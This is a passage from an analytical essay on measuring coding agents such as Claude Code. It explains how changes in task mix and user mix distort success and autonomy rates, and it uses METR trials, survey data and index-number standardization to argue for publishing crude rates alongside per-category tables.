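Pearl also cites a theorem to explain why reversals seem impossible. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. A drug doesn't change anyone's sex, so the condition holds when the subgroups are men and women. But a better coding agent can easily change which tasks people bring, so the overall rate can fall even when the agent improves on every task.

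Adjusting for something that the factor under study affects can also leave groups that differ in other ways. Anthropic compared sessions that had run into trouble, such as a failed test. Of these, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. But experts hit trouble less often, so their troubled sessions probably involve harder problems. Judged by freelance prices, those sessions were worth about twice as much, on average, as novices' troubled sessions. Anthropic says this difference may explain part of the gap in recovery rates. However, harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the 11-point gap more probably understates the advantage of expertise. The comparison already matches sessions by broad bands of value, which should limit the distortion.

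### Evidence that better agents change the tasks

Claude Code's shift away from bug fixing fits either scenario. A better agent may write code that breaks less often, or people may trust it with tasks they used to do themselves. Many of the new users also have different jobs. The fastest-growing occupations outside software were in management, sales and law, which involve less debugging.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on tasks in early 2025. In August 2025 it began a new trial that eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

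In the new estimates, developers from the first trial took 18% *less* time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some also said that agents had changed the types of task they attempted.

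Developers listed their tasks before random assignment, so the assignment made the two groups of tasks comparable but could not affect which tasks were listed. The trial therefore measured the effect of AI on tasks that developers were willing to do with or without it. It could not measure any effect AI has by changing which tasks developers choose. Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI would allow their task choices to change. METR lists this design among its options, but expects that even more developers would refuse and that the estimates would be less precise.

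Data on OpenAI's Codex also suggest that people bring harder tasks as agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Heavier use may explain part of this rise, because someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one large one. Models also improved while users gained experience, so the two effects can't be separated in these figures.

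Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment in which Dillon and colleagues gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The tool saved them time, but there was little evidence that it changed the quantity or composition of their tasks. It did far less on its own than current coding agents do, so the result is weak evidence about those agents.

The task mix also changes as users gain experience. A large majority of respondents in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) said they hand over more work as they gain experience with agents. If they would have done so with an unchanged agent, the part of the shift due to experience is a confounder, even though the agent improved at the same time.

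Adjusting for the mix of users may matter more than adjusting for the mix of tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of activity, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities, and about 70% of the variation remained after allowing for both. These ratings are self-reports, not records of behavior, but a change in who uses a product could affect its autonomy rate as much as a change in what they use it for. Following a fixed group of users, or giving each user a separate baseline in a regression, would guard against this.

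### Old tasks or new tasks as the base

An analyst who adjusts for task mix must still choose which period's tasks to hold fixed. METR (2026) illustrates this choice in a note on how much AI speeds up work. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so writes four documents and eight pull requests.

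- The *old* tasks, four documents and four pull requests, now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The *new* tasks, four documents and eight pull requests, would have taken 12 hours without AI and now take eight, a gain of 50%.

METR shows that the true gain in the value of the engineer's work lies between these figures, under simplifying assumptions that include the engineer choosing tasks well. The range widens as the tool improves. In a second example, the engineer completes pull requests five times as fast with AI, and the two figures are 67% and 200%. A person may take on a task only because AI has made it quick, so the time it would have taken by hand is a poor guide to its value.

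A survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 fits this pattern. METR (2026) asked them how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected such a gap because people move toward tasks that AI has made faster. The respondents were a self-selected group estimating their own productivity, which people often overestimate, so the difference between the answers is more informative than either number.

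Economists face the same choice when they measure inflation. A Laspeyres index uses the quantities people bought in the base year, and a Paasche index uses the quantities they buy now. Kitagawa noted in 1964 that standardization has direct counterparts to both. In the constructed trend, standardizing to the old mix gives a relative gain of about 10% (from 80% to 87.8%), and standardizing to the new mix gives 18% (from 60% to 71%). Fisher's "ideal" index, the geometric mean of the two, gives 14%.

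The new mix gives the larger gain here because users moved toward refactors, where the agent had improved more. The difference between the two gains is the change in each category's share multiplied by the change in its rate, summed over the categories, which here is 0.4 × (15 − 7), or 3.2 percentage points. If users had moved toward edits, the old mix would have given the larger gain.

An old base also becomes less relevant as the task mix changes. October's mix would give bug fixing a third of the weight in any Claude Code trend, although bug fixing made up only 19% of sessions by April. A company could keep one base for a year, then switch to a new one and publish results under both sets of weights for an overlapping period, so that readers can see how much of any jump comes from the change of base.

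### Which rate to publish

The figures in the constructed trend answer different questions.

| Question | Suitable figure | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How much of today's work needs a person? | Crude rate | 29% of sessions, up from 20% |
| Has the agent improved at the work people used to bring? | Rate standardized to the earlier mix | Up 7.8 points |
| Has it improved at the work they bring now? | Rate standardized to the later mix | Up 11 points |
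| How would it do on a team's own work? | Rates by category | 83.6% if a fifth of the team's sessions are refactors |
| What did the improvement do to the overall rate? | Crude rates from a trial that leaves users free to choose tasks | Unknown, probably between −9 and +11 points |

The reason to publish the crude rate is that it describes what happened. Sessions in which someone has to step in rise from 200 to 290 per 1,000, and a standardized rate alone would hide that increase. But a company judged by its crude rate has a reason to discourage difficult work. It could raise the rate from 71% to 92% by refusing refactors, which would make the product less useful.

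A standardized rate doesn't reward that behavior, and it is a better guide to whether the agent has improved. It remains informative even when the better agent caused the change in mix, as long as nobody presents it as the whole effect of the improvement. But it depends on a chosen mix and on task labels, and it describes a workload that may no longer exist.

A table of counts and rates by category is the most useful of the three, because readers can calculate the crude and standardized rates from it. They can also apply their own task mix and see whether an average hides very different changes across categories. Rates for small categories can be unreliable, and privacy rules may prevent a company from publishing them, but the company can combine those categories. For a product whose work changes as quickly as Claude Code's, a company should publish the crude rate and the category table together,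 with the standardized rate as a summary of the table.

### Types of task with no earlier rate

As an agent improves, people may also give it new kinds of work. Suppose the later mix is 40% edits, 40% refactors and 20% overnight migrations, in which the agent moves a whole codebase to another programming language. It finishes 30% of the migrations alone, so the later crude rate is 62.8%. The earlier period has no migrations to compare these with.

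Standardizing to the earlier mix gives migrations no weight, so the gain is still 7.8 points. That figure describes the old tasks fairly but leaves out a fifth of the current work. The analyst could instead keep only the shared categories and scale their weights up to 50% each. The gain is then 11 points, and a careful analyst would add that this figure covers 80% of the later sessions.

Using the entire later mix requires a guess at how the old agent would have done on migrations.

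| Assumed earlier rate on migrations | Earlier rate at the later mix | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | +14.8 points |
| 30%, the same as the later rate | 54% | +8.8 points |
| 100% | 68% | −5.2 points |

The last row is an extreme bound. If the new agent is at least as good at migrations as the old one was, the gain lies between 8.8 and 14.8 points. Assuming a 0% success rate for the old agent means treating every job that nobody tried as one it would have failed, but users may never have thought of asking, or the product's time limit may have stopped them.

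The developer could measure this instead of guessing by assigning the old model to a random sample of current sessions, without telling users which model they have. Because users would choose their tasks before they could notice any difference, this would compare the two models on today's work, including migrations. Assigning some users to the old model for several months would answer the other question, since they would have time to learn what it can't do and stop asking for it.
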